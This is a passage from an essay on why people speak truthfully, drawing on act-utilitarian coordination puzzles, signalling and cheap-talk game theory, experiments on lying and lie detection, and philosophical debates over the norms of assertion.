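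Team reasoning does not help when there are only two answers, because both arrangements are then equally good. People often solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In an example of David Gauthier's that Sugden retells, set in 1910, a woman is travelling from Leicester to meet a friend in London, and both realise too late that trains from Leicester arrive at two London stations at the time they agreed. Both may well choose St Pancras, because more trains on that route go there. Telling the truth stands out in a similar way for people who already speak English, since going left is the obvious response to "left". But that response is obvious only because the word already has its meaning, so it can't explain how people first came to use words in a regular way.

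### Do act-utilitarians have anything else to go on?

Lewis thought that Hodgson had created the problem by leaving premises out. According to the abstract of Lewis's "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972) on PhilArchive, Hodgson tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from the premises he gave them in describing the example. Lewis's own example, as Piper reports it, has two act-utilitarians in separate rooms. Each must press a red button or a green one, and all goes well only if they press the same one. If the first says that she has pressed red, Lewis lets the second assume that she is truthful whenever it is best for him to have true beliefs about what she knows. This assumption adds to Hodgson's description without contradicting it. If the second relies on her in this way, telling him the truth is the best thing she can do.

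Allan Gibbard drew the extra premise from people's past behavior. Piper describes a case from Gibbard's dissertation, *Utilitarianisms and Coordination* (1971), in which two act-utilitarians have agreed to play tennis, and each will go to the courts if and only if he thinks it likely enough that the other will. Gibbard supposed that both know whether people in their society have kept such agreements before. A history of kept agreements would give each a reason to expect the other to come. Gibbard suggested that such a history might begin with people keeping agreements in order to teach others what to expect. If everyone had just openly converted to act-utilitarianism, this would sometimes be the best thing to do.

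J. L. Mackie also thought Hodgson too pessimistic. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, his "The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism" (1973) uses simple games to argue that act-utilitarians could cooperate and come close to telling the truth. He conceded that promising would have only a limited role among them, because it normally helps people with different purposes to compromise, and act-utilitarians all have the same purpose.

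Piper replies that Gibbard and Lewis assume what they need to explain. A history of kept agreements presupposes that act-utilitarians can make agreements, and Lewis's premise presupposes that truthfulness can have the best consequences among them. She also denies that the tennis players have only two options, going to the courts and staying at home. Since neither has any idea what the other will do, the possibilities also include walking the dog, breaking a window and doing a headstand. And she doubts that keeping an agreement would teach anybody anything. If somebody happened to keep a promise that nobody expected him to keep, the promise would have done no good, so other act-utilitarians would have no reason to expect him to keep the next one.

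In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a chapter of a later book, Piper considers a suggestion she credits to John Rawls, that people who were honest before their conversion might carry on being honest. She answers that once they all know that everyone does only what is best, they can learn nothing from their old habits until they have worked out afresh which acts are best. This answer seems hasty. If they all know that they told the truth and believed one another yesterday, each has reason to think that the others still expect the truth today. As long as they do, telling the truth is usually still best, and nobody gains by being the first to stop.

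The exception is a lie that would do more good than the truth. Singer thought such cases would be rare, because act-utilitarians wouldn't have the usual motives for lying, such as malice and pride. Piper answers that benevolence can also be a motive for lying, and MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example "you look lovely in that hat". So people could well stay honest about trains for longer than they do about how someone looks in a hat.

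Piper's claim that a kept promise teaches nothing has a parallel in Hodgson's treatment of punishment, which Regan examines. Suppose a dictator punishes only to deter, and everyone knows how many chances to offend there will be. He has no reason to punish an offence at the last chance, because nothing is left to deter. Everyone knows this, so punishing an offence at the second-last chance will not deter anyone either, and so on back to the first. Regan points out that this argument assumes the dictator's actions have no effect on what people expect of him. It fails if punishing one offence makes people expect punishment even a little more next time. The same objection applies to directions, because a visitor who follows a stranger's directions on a whim and finds the station has learned something about her, even if he expected nothing from her.

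These replies show that act-utilitarians could sustain truthfulness once it existed, and that luck might be enough to start it. Hodgson and Piper still seem right that act-utilitarians could not start it by calculation alone. *Act utilitarianism and dynamic deliberation* (1994) reaches a similar conclusion about certain coordination problems, even when the agents use a newer method of computing expected utility.

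### Reid's two dispositions

Two centuries before Hodgson, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described people who don't need to calculate. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he held that human beings have two natural dispositions that fit each other. He called the first the principle of veracity, a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to convey what one thinks. On this view, people need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth. The second is the principle of credulity, a disposition "to confide in the veracity of others, and to believe what they tell us" (quoted in *T. Reid's argument*).

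Reid argued that credulity, the tendency to accept what others say, can't come from experience. If people learned to believe others by finding that what they said was usually true, credulity would grow as they gained experience and became better at reasoning. As *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes his view, credulity is instead unlimited in children, and people learn to resist it as they grow up. The paper proposes that people start with a rule to accept what others assert, and learn from experience when to override it. Different people learn different exceptions, so two people can respond differently to the same statement.

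Someone who thinks trust is learned could answer that young children mostly hear from people who care for them and seldom lie to them, and that they meet less honest people later. Their trust would then weaken with age even if they had learned it from experience. But even on this explanation, a child takes in what she hears before she has any record to judge it by, so some readiness to believe probably has to come first.

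Reid's dispositions would supply the kind of premise Lewis said Hodgson had left out, even if they were weak. Suppose there are two possible answers and speakers are naturally inclined to tell the truth 51 times in 100. A hearer who believes them will be right 51 per cent of the time, and one who disbelieves them 49 per cent, so a hearer who knows about the inclination should believe them. A speaker who knows that hearers will reason this way should then tell the truth every time. Singer also seems to have thought that even a perfect act-utilitarian would be slightly more likely to tell the truth than to lie, and MIT OpenCourseWare asks why anyone should think so. Reid would answer that people are inclined to tell the truth before they start calculating.

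That does not explain how words got their meanings, because a disposition to speak the truth is useless to someone who has no signs to speak it with.

### Signals without prior agreement

In 1969 Lewis introduced a game in which signals have no meaning at the start, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms later studied whether very simple learners could solve it. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes the game as played repeatedly by a sender, who sees how things are and chooses a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both get a reward if the act suits the situation, and nothing otherwise.

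In the smallest version, it is either raining or dry. The sender shows a red or a blue card, and the receiver takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that such a game has two signalling systems, meaning arrangements that always succeed. Red can stand for rain and blue for dry weather, or the other way round. Nothing favours either system, just as nothing favoured truth over systematic lying in the two-answer game.

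Hu and colleagues' learners are more likely to repeat whatever has earned them rewards before, and they do not reason about each other. Drawing balls from urns illustrates how they learn. The sender has one urn for rain and one for dry weather, each containing one red ball and one blue ball. The receiver has an urn for each colour of card, each containing one ball for taking the umbrella and one for leaving it. On a wet day the sender draws a ball from the rain urn and shows a card of that colour, and the receiver draws from the urn for that card. Both put their balls back, and if the receiver has taken the umbrella, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

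At first they succeed half the time, by luck. Suppose that on the first wet day the sender happens to show red and the receiver happens to take the umbrella. The chance that the sender shows red on the next wet day rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance that the receiver takes the umbrella on seeing red. Averaged over wet and dry days, their chance of success rises only from 50 per cent to a little over 51 per cent. But further successes are now slightly more likely, and each one adds more balls.

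According to Hu and colleagues, Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that players who learn in this way eventually arrive at one of the two perfect systems when there are two states, two signals and two acts. Hu and colleagues study a general model in which all states are equally likely, exactly one act suits each state, and both players always win or lose together. The players don't need to know they are playing a communication game.

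This avoids Hodgson's problem, because the players need no expectations about each other before they begin. The first success happens by chance. The receiver becomes more likely to take an umbrella on seeing red in the same rounds in which red becomes a sign of rain, so the sender never has to wait for the receiver to believe a signal that already means rain. Something like an expectation develops with the meaning, at least if a growing tendency to act on a signal counts as one. But the model gives the players a short, fixed list of signals and acts, so it does not answer Piper's complaint that real people have almost unlimited options. It also leaves out senders who would gain from the receiver's mistakes.

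With more states, even players who share every reward may not reach a perfect system. Hu and colleagues proved that the players' average success tends to rise and eventually settles, but can settle below the maximum. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of weather and three cards. The players may come to use both red and blue for rain, which leaves only green for snow and fog. The receiver then always gets rain right but has to guess when the card is green, so the players succeed two times in three. Hu and colleagues remark that most languages have flaws of this kind. English has both "begin" and "start" for much the same thing, but only one word, "bank", for the side of a river and a place to keep money.

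## What keeps speakers truthful when a lie would pay?

The players in the umbrella game always won or lost together, so neither could profit by misleading the other. A man selling second-hand lamps at a market can profit by misleading a buyer, because he has tested every lamp, she can't test one until she gets it home, and he earns as much from a dud as from a working one.

### How much a statement tells a hearer

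The seller picks up a lamp and says, "This one's sound." His words give the buyer a reason to believe the lamp is sound only if he is more likely to say them about a sound lamp than about a bad one. If he says them about every lamp, she learns nothing about this one from them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. To find how likely a lamp is to be sound once he has called it sound, take all the lamps he would call sound and ask what share of them really are:

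P(sound | "sound") = P("sound" | sound) × P(sound) / [P("sound" | sound) × P(sound) + P("sound" | bad) × P(bad)]

Here P(sound) is the buyer's confidence that a lamp is sound before the speaker says anything, and P("sound" | bad) is the chance that the speaker calls a lamp sound when it is bad.

Suppose half the seller's lamps are sound. He always calls a sound lamp sound, and he calls a bad one sound a fraction *q* of the time. Out of 200 lamps, he calls 100 + 100*q* sound, and 100 of those really are. A lamp he calls sound is therefore sound with probability 100/(100 + 100*q*), or 1/(1 + *q*). If he never lies, the buyer can be certain that a lamp he calls sound is sound. If he lies about half the bad lamps, her confidence should be two-thirds. If he lies about all of them, it should be one-half, the same as before he spoke.

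If she buys only when she is at least 75 per cent confident, *q* can be at most 1/3. The seller can therefore lie about up to one bad lamp in three and still be worth listening to. For this buyer, that puts a figure on the "often enough" in Wilson and Sperber's platitude about truthfulness. If only one lamp in five were sound, he could lie about no more than one bad lamp in twelve, because he would have more bad lamps to lie about.

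This calculation involves only a predictive expectation. The buyer needs to estimate *q*, and the result is the same whether or not she would resent a lie.

### A seller who meets each buyer once

Suppose the seller is passing through town. He will never see these buyers again, nobody will fine him, and he has no scruples. If buyers acted on his word, he would call every bad lamp sound to get the sale. But then *q* is 1, his word leaves the buyer 50 per cent sure that a lamp is sound, and she doesn't buy. She can work this out before he speaks. He can't settle on lying about one bad lamp in three either, because once buyers acted on his word, he would gain by lying about the other two as well. Both sides lose, since half the lamps are sound and she would gladly have bought one of those.

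Economists call such talk "cheap talk", which Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin define as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs" (quoted in Amadae 2018, *Game theory, cheap talk and post-truth politics*). According to Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), such messages can be informative only if speakers who know different things want different responses. A seller with a bad lamp and a seller with a good one both want the buyer to buy, so they will say the same thing. Amadae repeats Farrell and Rabin's example of a job candidate who would like the better-paid post whether or not she has the skills for it, which gives an employer little reason to take her word that she has them.

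The seller would do better if he could commit in advance to how often he lies. Wolitzky (2024) shows this in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes, using an example with the same 75 per cent threshold and the same rate of one lie in three. A lamp seller who can't bind himself to anything sells no lamps. If he could bind himself to complete honesty, he would sell the 100 sound lamps out of every 200. If he could bind himself to lie about exactly a third of the bad ones, he would sell about 133, since the buyer would still be just confident enough to buy.

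Even this seller can say something useful if he has two lamps and the buyer wants at most one. Wolitzky sets out an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which the buyer values each of two goods, and the best other use of her money, at something between 0 and 1. The seller earns the same on either good. If he says nothing, she buys half the time. If he tells her which is better, she buys two-thirds of the time. He has no reason to lie, because he would gain nothing by recommending the worse one.

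This arrangement is delicate because the seller has no positive reason to tell the truth either. Wolitzky doubts that it would survive small changes in what the seller wants. For example, a slightly higher margin on one lamp might tempt him to recommend it. In an experiment, Chung and Harbaugh found that decision makers partly discounted biased recommendations. Telling people about an expert's incentives could improve communication, but it did not ensure unbiased advice.

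### When interests partly agree

Most speakers share some of their listener's interests but not all. A mechanic may want a customer's car to run well but also want her to order somewhat more work than it needs. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that such a speaker can convey less information as the two people's interests diverge.

In their standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Here it is the amount of work the car needs, from none to a complete overhaul. The owner wants to order exactly that amount, and the mechanic wants her to order more by a fixed bias, *b*. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between what she orders and what that person wanted. Suppose *b* is 0.1. If she believed exact figures, he would say 0.6 for a car that needed 0.5. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would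 then add 0.2, and soon the figures would be useless.

Rougher statements can still be believed. Suppose he says "minor" for any car that needs less than 0.3 and "major" for the rest. When the owner hears "minor" she orders 0.15, the middle of that range, and for "major" she orders 0.65. If a car needs 0.25, he would like her to order 0.35. Saying "minor" leads her to order 0.2 too little, but saying "major" leads her to order 0.3 too much, so he says "minor". He would like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available is too large. The boundary has to be at 0.3 because, for a car that needs exactly that much, he wants her to order 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65.

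The same reasoning limits how many different statements the mechanic can use. Wolitzky shows that each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three ranges would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 4*b* and *x* + 8*b*. These can add up to 1 only if 12*b* is less than 1, so the bias must be below 1/12, or about 0.083. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven different statements, while a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. Two statements require a bias below 1/4, and at 1/4 or above the owner learns nothing from what the mechanic says.

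With a bias of 0.1, two messages cut the owner's average squared error by 63 per cent compared with none. The mechanic gains too, because in this example both of them do better the more she learns. He would therefore benefit if something stopped him from exaggerating. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication takes this form for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such outcomes exist, but the theorem was correct and they supplied a sound proof.

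It is also always possible that no information passes. If owners ignore mechanics, mechanics have no reason to choose their words carefully, and then owners are right to ignore them. Wolitzky and Sobel both describe conditions that rule this out. Suppose a few mechanics always give the exact figure and a few owners always take it at face value, that mechanics never give a lower figure for a car that needs more work, and that owners never order less work on hearing a higher figure. Then only the most informative outcome remains in the standard example, however rare the honest mechanics and trusting owners are. A little of the natural honesty and credulity that Reid described could therefore affect how everyone else talks.

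### What makes a lie cost more than it gains

Buyers could not believe the travelling seller because he met each of them only once. Suppose instead that he has a permanent stall and a regular customer. A lie gains him 5, and being believed is worth 1 to him in every round. If he lies, she finds out and never believes him again. He values each round at δ times the one before it, where δ is between 0 and 1, partly because he is impatient and partly because one of them may move away. All the later rounds together are therefore worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). He does at least as well by being honest if this sum is at least 5, so δ must be at least 5/6. If he is not impatient, the chance of another round after each one must be at least 5/6.

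This assumes that she discovers every lie he tells. If she discovers only half of them, the later rounds must be worth at least 10 to him, so δ must be at least 10/11.

Repeated dealings give a stallholder a reason to be honest only if his customer will stop believing him when she finds out he has lied. A customer who trusted him whatever he did would give him no such reason, and one who had never trusted him would have no trust to withdraw. He stays truthful because she will go on expecting the truth only as long as he tells it. Repeated dealings do not create that expectation by themselves. Amadae notes that they make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. A stallholder whom nobody has ever believed can lie for years without being any worse off.

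Reputation puts the seller under the same pressure from buyers who have never met him but have heard how he treats others. It also lets them infer what sort of person he is. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is one chance in ten that he never lies, and that otherwise he lies about half of his bad lamps. When he calls a lamp sound and it works, she learns nothing about him, since either kind of seller would have said the same. She learns more when he admits that a lamp is bad, because an honest seller always does so and a dishonest one does so half the time. Each admission therefore doubles the odds that he is honest. Four admissions, with no lies in between, raise her confidence from 10 per cent to 64 per cent, but one discovered lie reduces it to zero.

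A dishonest seller may admit to a few bad lamps now so that he can sell other bad ones later. In a model by Pei (2023), hearers don't know how much a speaker dislikes lying. Speakers prefer to imitate people who dislike lying more, because hearers find those people more trustworthy. Good conduct is then weaker evidence of good character, although buyers still get true statements while the good conduct lasts.

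A fine can deter a seller who doesn't depend on repeat customers. If a lie earns him 5 and inspectors catch one lie in ten, the fine has to be at least 50. A seller can also set a penalty for himself by offering a money-back guarantee. The guarantee costs him little if the lamp is sound and a lot if it is bad, so a buyer can reasonably take it more seriously than his sales talk, provided she can find him again to claim the money.

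Checking can make trust unnecessary. Suppose lamps come in four grades, with 4 the best, and every seller can either prove his lamp's grade or keep quiet, but nobody can fake the proof. A seller with a grade 4 lamp will prove it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has grade 3 at best, so a seller with a grade 3 lamp gains by proving that, and a seller with a grade 2 lamp follows. Only sellers of grade 1 lamps gain nothing from proof. Sobel calls this unravelling. The proofs let buyers work out every lamp's grade without having to judge anyone's honesty. Occasional checks, by contrast, leave most statements unchecked but make lying riskier.

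A hearer can also ask a second speaker. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which someone consults two advisers, follows them if they agree, and does something they would both hate if they disagree. Neither adviser then gains by lying alone. But this works only if such an action exists, and competition between speakers can also fail to keep them truthful. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders, each with private information about their own preferences, sent messages to the same receiver at the same time. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more over time as communication broke down.

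Finally, some people dislike lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this dislike as a cost of departing from the truth. Even the travelling seller will be honest if his dislike of lying outweighs the 5 he would gain. Not every seller has to feel this way for buyers to keep buying. If two-thirds of passing sellers cannot bring themselves to lie, and the rest lie about every bad lamp, a buyer who can't tell them apart faces an average *q* of 1/3. Buying is then just worthwhile, so the dishonest third profit from the honesty of the others.

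### How much do people lie when nobody can catch them?

Experiments can test whether enough people dislike lying. Many researchers use a design by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi in which a subject rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives money in proportion to it. The experimenters can't tell whether any particular person lied, but they can compare a group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

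*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. On its scale, a group scores 0 if it earns what honest reports would earn and 1 if everybody claims the best-paid outcome. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The maximum gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, but higher stakes made very little difference. People who reported repeatedly claimed less, if anything.

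For a coin toss that pays only on heads, a score of 0.234 would mean that about 23 per cent of the people who tossed tails claimed heads. If sellers lied about bad lamps at that rate, a seller's assurance would raise a buyer's confidence that a lamp is good from 50 to 81 per cent, and she would buy it.

This comparison probably makes sellers look more honest than they are. Abeler and colleagues excluded experiments that people could choose to join after learning the rules, whereas a trade where lying is profitable may well attract people who don't mind lying. The subjects also didn't face a buyer who would act on what they said. The money usually came from the experimenters, which might have made lying feel more harmless or more risky, but people behaved much the same in almost a dozen studies where it came from another subject.

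To find out why people held back, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 subjects. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the well-paid outcome. When the experimenters raised the chance of that outcome from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. A wish to look honest explains this rise, since claiming a common outcome arouses less suspicion, but a simple dislike of lying does not, because the lie is the same in both cases. People also overclaimed less when the draw took place on a computer and the experimenters could see the true result.

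Abeler and colleagues conclude that people mainly want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. A wish to look honest is not enough on its own either, because the models predict that people who cared only about appearances would often all give the same report, and this never happened. If they are right, people's honesty depends partly on what they think others will believe about them, even when nobody could prove a lie.

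Another experiment bears on the causal version of the dependence claim, which says that the practice of making statements would decline if people stopped expecting the truth. The experimenters led some subjects to expect more of the others to claim the high-paying outcome, raising their estimates by more than 20 percentage points. These subjects did not claim it more often themselves. So, at least in the short run, expecting more lying does not lead people to lie more. The experiment could not show what would happen over years or if hearers stopped listening.

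Amadae argues that strategic calculation is not a sufficient model of everyday conversation, and these results give her some support. But interests clearly matter when a hearer has to act on what a speaker says. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) sums up 25 years of experiments on cheap talk. People share less information as their interests diverge, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but the experiments give little or no support to the theory's exact predictions about messages and actions.

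People usually lean toward honesty. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found that senders revealed more of the truth than the theory allows even in its most informative outcome, and that receivers relied on their messages more than predicted. Yet average payoffs on both sides were very close to the theory's predictions. The receivers' extra trust was at least partly justified, because the messages did carry extra information.

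It is less clear that these senders disliked lying. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) compared messages that a hearer would act on with messages sent in a non-strategic setting. When a hearer would act on the message, the vast majority of truthful messages were also the sender's best choice given her beliefs about the hearer. Even a sender who does not mind lying may do best by telling the truth if she expects to be believed only when she is truthful, or expects the hearer to overcorrect for exaggeration.

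### How unevenly are lies spread?

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly rely on people to count their own lies. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60 per cent said they had told none, and 5 per cent told almost half of the lies reported.

Serota and Levine (2014), in *A Few Prolific Liars*, reanalysed a British survey that the Science Museum in London had commissioned for an exhibition. The 2,980 adults reported an average of 2.08 lies a day, 1.66 of them white lies and 0.41 big ones. Prolific liars, defined as people who told five or more lies a day, made up 9.7 per cent of the sample. They averaged about nine lies a day, which works out at about 43 per cent of all the lies. Everyone else averaged 1.31.

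Three-quarters of the British sample said they told at least one white lie on an average day, which doesn't quite fit the picture of a mostly honest majority. But only about a fifth reported telling any big lies. The boundary at five lies is also partly a product of the method. Serota and Levine removed the heaviest liars step by step until the remaining answers fitted the pattern expected of rare, independent events. The boundary marks where answers begin to depart from that pattern, but it doesn't prove that prolific liars are a separate kind of person.

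People who lie often may also lie in surveys about how often they lie. Serota and Levine cite a Dutch study by Halevy and colleagues that tested this by having some of the people who had answered such a survey roll a die in private for money. Those who admitted to more lies also tended to report higher rolls, with a correlation of 0.39. The survey answers are therefore somewhat informative, but a correlation of that size still leaves room for many people who were honest in one task and dishonest in the other. Levine notes on his website that Debey and colleagues replicated the uneven pattern.

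A later study followed university students over time. According to a summary by Markowitz (2022), a few students again told far more lies than the rest, and 90 per cent of the lies were white lies. The number of lies people told also varied a good deal from day to day, and some people had "bad lie days" on which they lied more than usual. The chance of being lied to therefore depends on the speaker and sometimes on the day. A buyer who applied the national average to every seller would trust the prolific liars too much and most other people too little.

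### Can hearers spot a lie?

Buyers mostly can't see a lie in a seller's face, so the risk of being caught that way does little to keep him truthful. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many experiments on lie detection in a 2006 analysis. Serota and Levine report that the people in those experiments, who had no special training or equipment, judged correctly about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They accepted 61 per cent of the true statements and 53 per cent of the lies. By Bayes' rule, these rates imply that a buyer who is 50 per cent confident in a statement should become about 54 per cent confident after deciding that the seller seems honest.

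Experiments on lie detection typically contain about as many lies as truths, unlike most conversation. If nine statements in ten were true, judges with the same habits as those in the experiments would be right about 60 per cent of the time, and somebody who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time. Levine's truth-default theory starts from this advantage. It holds that people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it is false, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with what they already know. This habit usually serves hearers well because most people are honest most of the time, although a prolific liar will sometimes deceive them.

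In "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010), Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue instead that people would not have come to depend so heavily on communication if others could easily exploit them through it. Hearers therefore keep track of how competent and honest speakers are, and compare what they hear with what they already believe. Much of this takes no deliberate effort, just as a person walking down a crowded street trusts others not to bump into her but notices if one of them is staggering. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are generally more likely to be too stubborn than too gullible.

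The two sides disagree most sharply about whether understanding a statement involves believing it for a moment. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read made-up definitions of foreign words and then learned whether each was true or false. Those who were interrupted at that point later tended to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false. This suggests that people believe first and reject afterwards. But in 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when learning that a statement was false was informative. Learning that an unfamiliar word does not mean "star" tells people little, so Gilbert's subjects may have had no reason to remember which definitions were false.

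The poor results on lie detection don't settle the dispute, because the judges usually watched strangers talk about things the judges could not check, with no track record to go by. This removed most of the evidence a vigilant hearer is supposed to use. The cheap-talk experiments are a better test of whether hearers notice motives. Chung and Harbaugh's decision makers discounted advice from biased experts, as both theories would predict, but they did not discount it fully.

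Both theories also predict that the lamp buyer will be wary, because the seller's motive is plain. They differ about a visitor who asks a stranger the way to the station, when nothing suggests a lie. On Levine's theory, the visitor doesn't consider whether the stranger might be lying, while on Sperber and Mercier's, he has already checked, without noticing, that her directions make sense and that she seems to know the town. He follows the directions in either case, but the difference would matter if strangers in that town began to give false ones. A visitor who had been checking all along would probably notice sooner and stop asking sooner.

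## Is a duty to be truthful part of what it is to assert something?

If a stranger sends a visitor to the canal for fun, the visitor has a complaint against her. The lamp buyer's calculations did not require any such complaint. The complaint depends on a standard, and several philosophers hold that asserting something is enough to make a speaker subject to it. If they are right, the normative expectation is part of the practice itself, and neither morality nor self-interest has to add it.

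### Rules that make an act what it is

Michael Dummett, in "Truth" (1959), compared speaking truly with winning a game. Somebody could list every legal move in chess and every position in which a game ends, and still leave out the point of the game, which is to checkmate the opponent. Dummett thought that a description of a language that merely sorted its statements into true and false would likewise leave out that speakers aim to make true ones. On this comparison, a speaker who says something false has failed to achieve the aim of asserting, but she hasn't necessarily broken a rule, just as a chess player can lose without cheating.

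According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle held that an assertion counts as an undertaking that things are as the speaker says. In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle added that the speaker expresses a belief, whether or not she has it, much as people can express sympathy they don't feel. A stranger who lies that the station is on the left still expresses the belief that it is there, so her lie is an insincere assertion and not some other act.

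In *Knowing and asserting*, Timothy Williamson (1996) looks for the rules of assertion by analogy with the rules of a game, though he grants that it is "by no means obvious" that assertion has any. He settles on a single rule, that one must assert something only if one knows it. He holds that assertion is by definition the one speech act that has this rule and no other. The rule applies to a speaker even if she doesn't obey it, so a liar still makes an assertion but breaks its rule. Someone who guesses that it will rain tomorrow breaks no such rule, because guessing doesn't have one.

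The rule is not a moral one. A man who gives away a friend's secret may follow it by saying only what he knows to be true, and a woman who lies to save a life may be right to break it. Kvanvig notes in *Norms of Assertion* that all parties to the debate accept that other considerations can outweigh such a norm.

### Knowledge, truth, justification or belief?

Many philosophers accept that assertion has a norm but think Williamson chose the wrong one. The truth norm permits a speaker to assert only what is true. The belief norm permits her to assert only what she believes, so it requires only sincerity. The justification norm permits her to assert only what she has good reason to believe. Some versions of the justification norm also require her to believe what she says, but the table uses the version that Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey defend, which does not.

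| What the speaker says | Knowledge | Truth | Justification | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your ticket lost", judging only by the odds (it did lose) | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| "I have a cat at home", just after thieves have taken it | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| "It's 4.35", from a stopped clock that happens to be right | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
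| "Humans evolved", from a teacher who knows the evidence but is a creationist | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| "Gate 24", on a hunch that turns out to be wrong | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| "He's in the cemetery", from Sartre's prisoner, who thinks he is lying | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

The knowledge norm forbids all six. That is an advantage in the cases of the hunch and the prisoner, but the norm's defenders have to explain why the cat owner seems to have done nothing wrong.

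The lottery is their best case. Suppose one of the million tickets in a fair lottery has won, but nobody in the room has seen the result. "Your ticket lost" is almost certain to be true, and far more likely to be true than the assurances that satisfied the lamp buyer. Yet the ticket holder can fairly object, "You don't know that." If hearers wanted only a high chance of truth, she would have no reason to object. The knowledge norm explains her objection, because the odds alone do not seem to give anybody knowledge that a ticket has lost. Another explanation is that she could work out the odds herself, so somebody who flatly tells her that she lost seems to have seen the result, and he misleads her if he has not.

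Honest mistakes count against the knowledge and truth norms. The cat owner had no reason to suspect a burglary, and "I have a cat at home" was surely the right answer to a friend who asked about pets. Worse, the truth norm implies that she would have complied by saying she had no cat, which would have been a lie. Williamson answers that she broke the rule reasonably and so has an excuse. Keith DeRose similarly separates following a rule from having good reason to think one is following it. Critics reply that if good reasons are enough to clear her, the norm might as well require only good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the distinction also makes the dispute harder to settle, because a philosopher who meets an awkward case can always say that people are judging the excuse and not the assertion.

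G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true, since it is often raining when somebody doesn't believe it is. The belief norm neatly explains why. To assert the whole sentence properly, the speaker must believe both halves. But if she believes that it is raining, the second half is false. She can therefore follow the norm only by believing something that her own belief makes false.

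Moore found "It is raining but I don't know that it is" just as absurd. The belief norm is less helpful here, since people often believe things that they admit they don't know. The knowledge norm requires the speaker to know that it is raining and also to know that she doesn't know this. Only truths can be known, so meeting the second requirement would mean failing the first, and no one could properly assert the sentence. The truth norm, by itself, permits both of Moore's sentences whenever they are true.

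This reasoning may also support a norm that is too strict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports that "It is raining but I'm not certain that it is" strikes many people as equally bad, which would support a norm of certainty so demanding that hardly anyone could make small talk. The argument that hearers feel free to ask "How do you know?" has the same problem, because they also ask "How can you be certain?" None of this requires a special rule to explain it. If people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, then a speaker who adds that she does not know it contradicts the impression she just gave. Moore's sentences show that hearers take an assertion as a sign that the speaker believes what she says and probably knows it, but they don't show that a rule defines the act of asserting.

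### Which norm do ordinary speakers apply?

Since philosophers' intuitions conflict, some researchers have asked other people for theirs. In one of John Turri's experiments, participants read a story in which somebody asks a man called Mallory whether avocados contain vitamin K. Participants tended to agree that Mallory should say that avocados contain it when he knew that they did, and to disagree when he didn't know.

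Kneer's *The norm of assertion* (2018) reports different results. In an experiment with 337 Americans, a woman named June looks at a station clock showing 5.30 and is about to tell a friend the time. Each participant read one of three versions. When the clock had stopped but happened to be right, just over a third said that June knew the time, yet more than nine in ten thought she should say it was 5.30 or that it was all right for her to say so. When the clock was wrong and the time was 4.18, 65 per cent said that she should say 5.30, and 85 per cent said that it would be appropriate or permitted. A second experiment, with 350 people and a story about a friend's car, had similar results.

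In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri replied that the wording of Kneer's questions had produced the gap. In the car story, Bob thinks that his friend Jill drives an American car, but she has recently replaced it with a Mercedes. Kneer asked simply whether Bob *should* say that she drives an American car, but the question about knowledge was whether he *really knows* it or *merely believes* it. Turri gave 201 people matching options for both questions. In the false version of the story, when the options were "should" or "should not" and "knows" or "doesn't know", 93 per cent said that Bob should say it and 60 per cent said that he knew it. When the options were "actually should" or "only thinks he should", 22 per cent chose "actually should", and when they were "actually knows" or "only thinks he knows", 2 per cent chose "actually knows".

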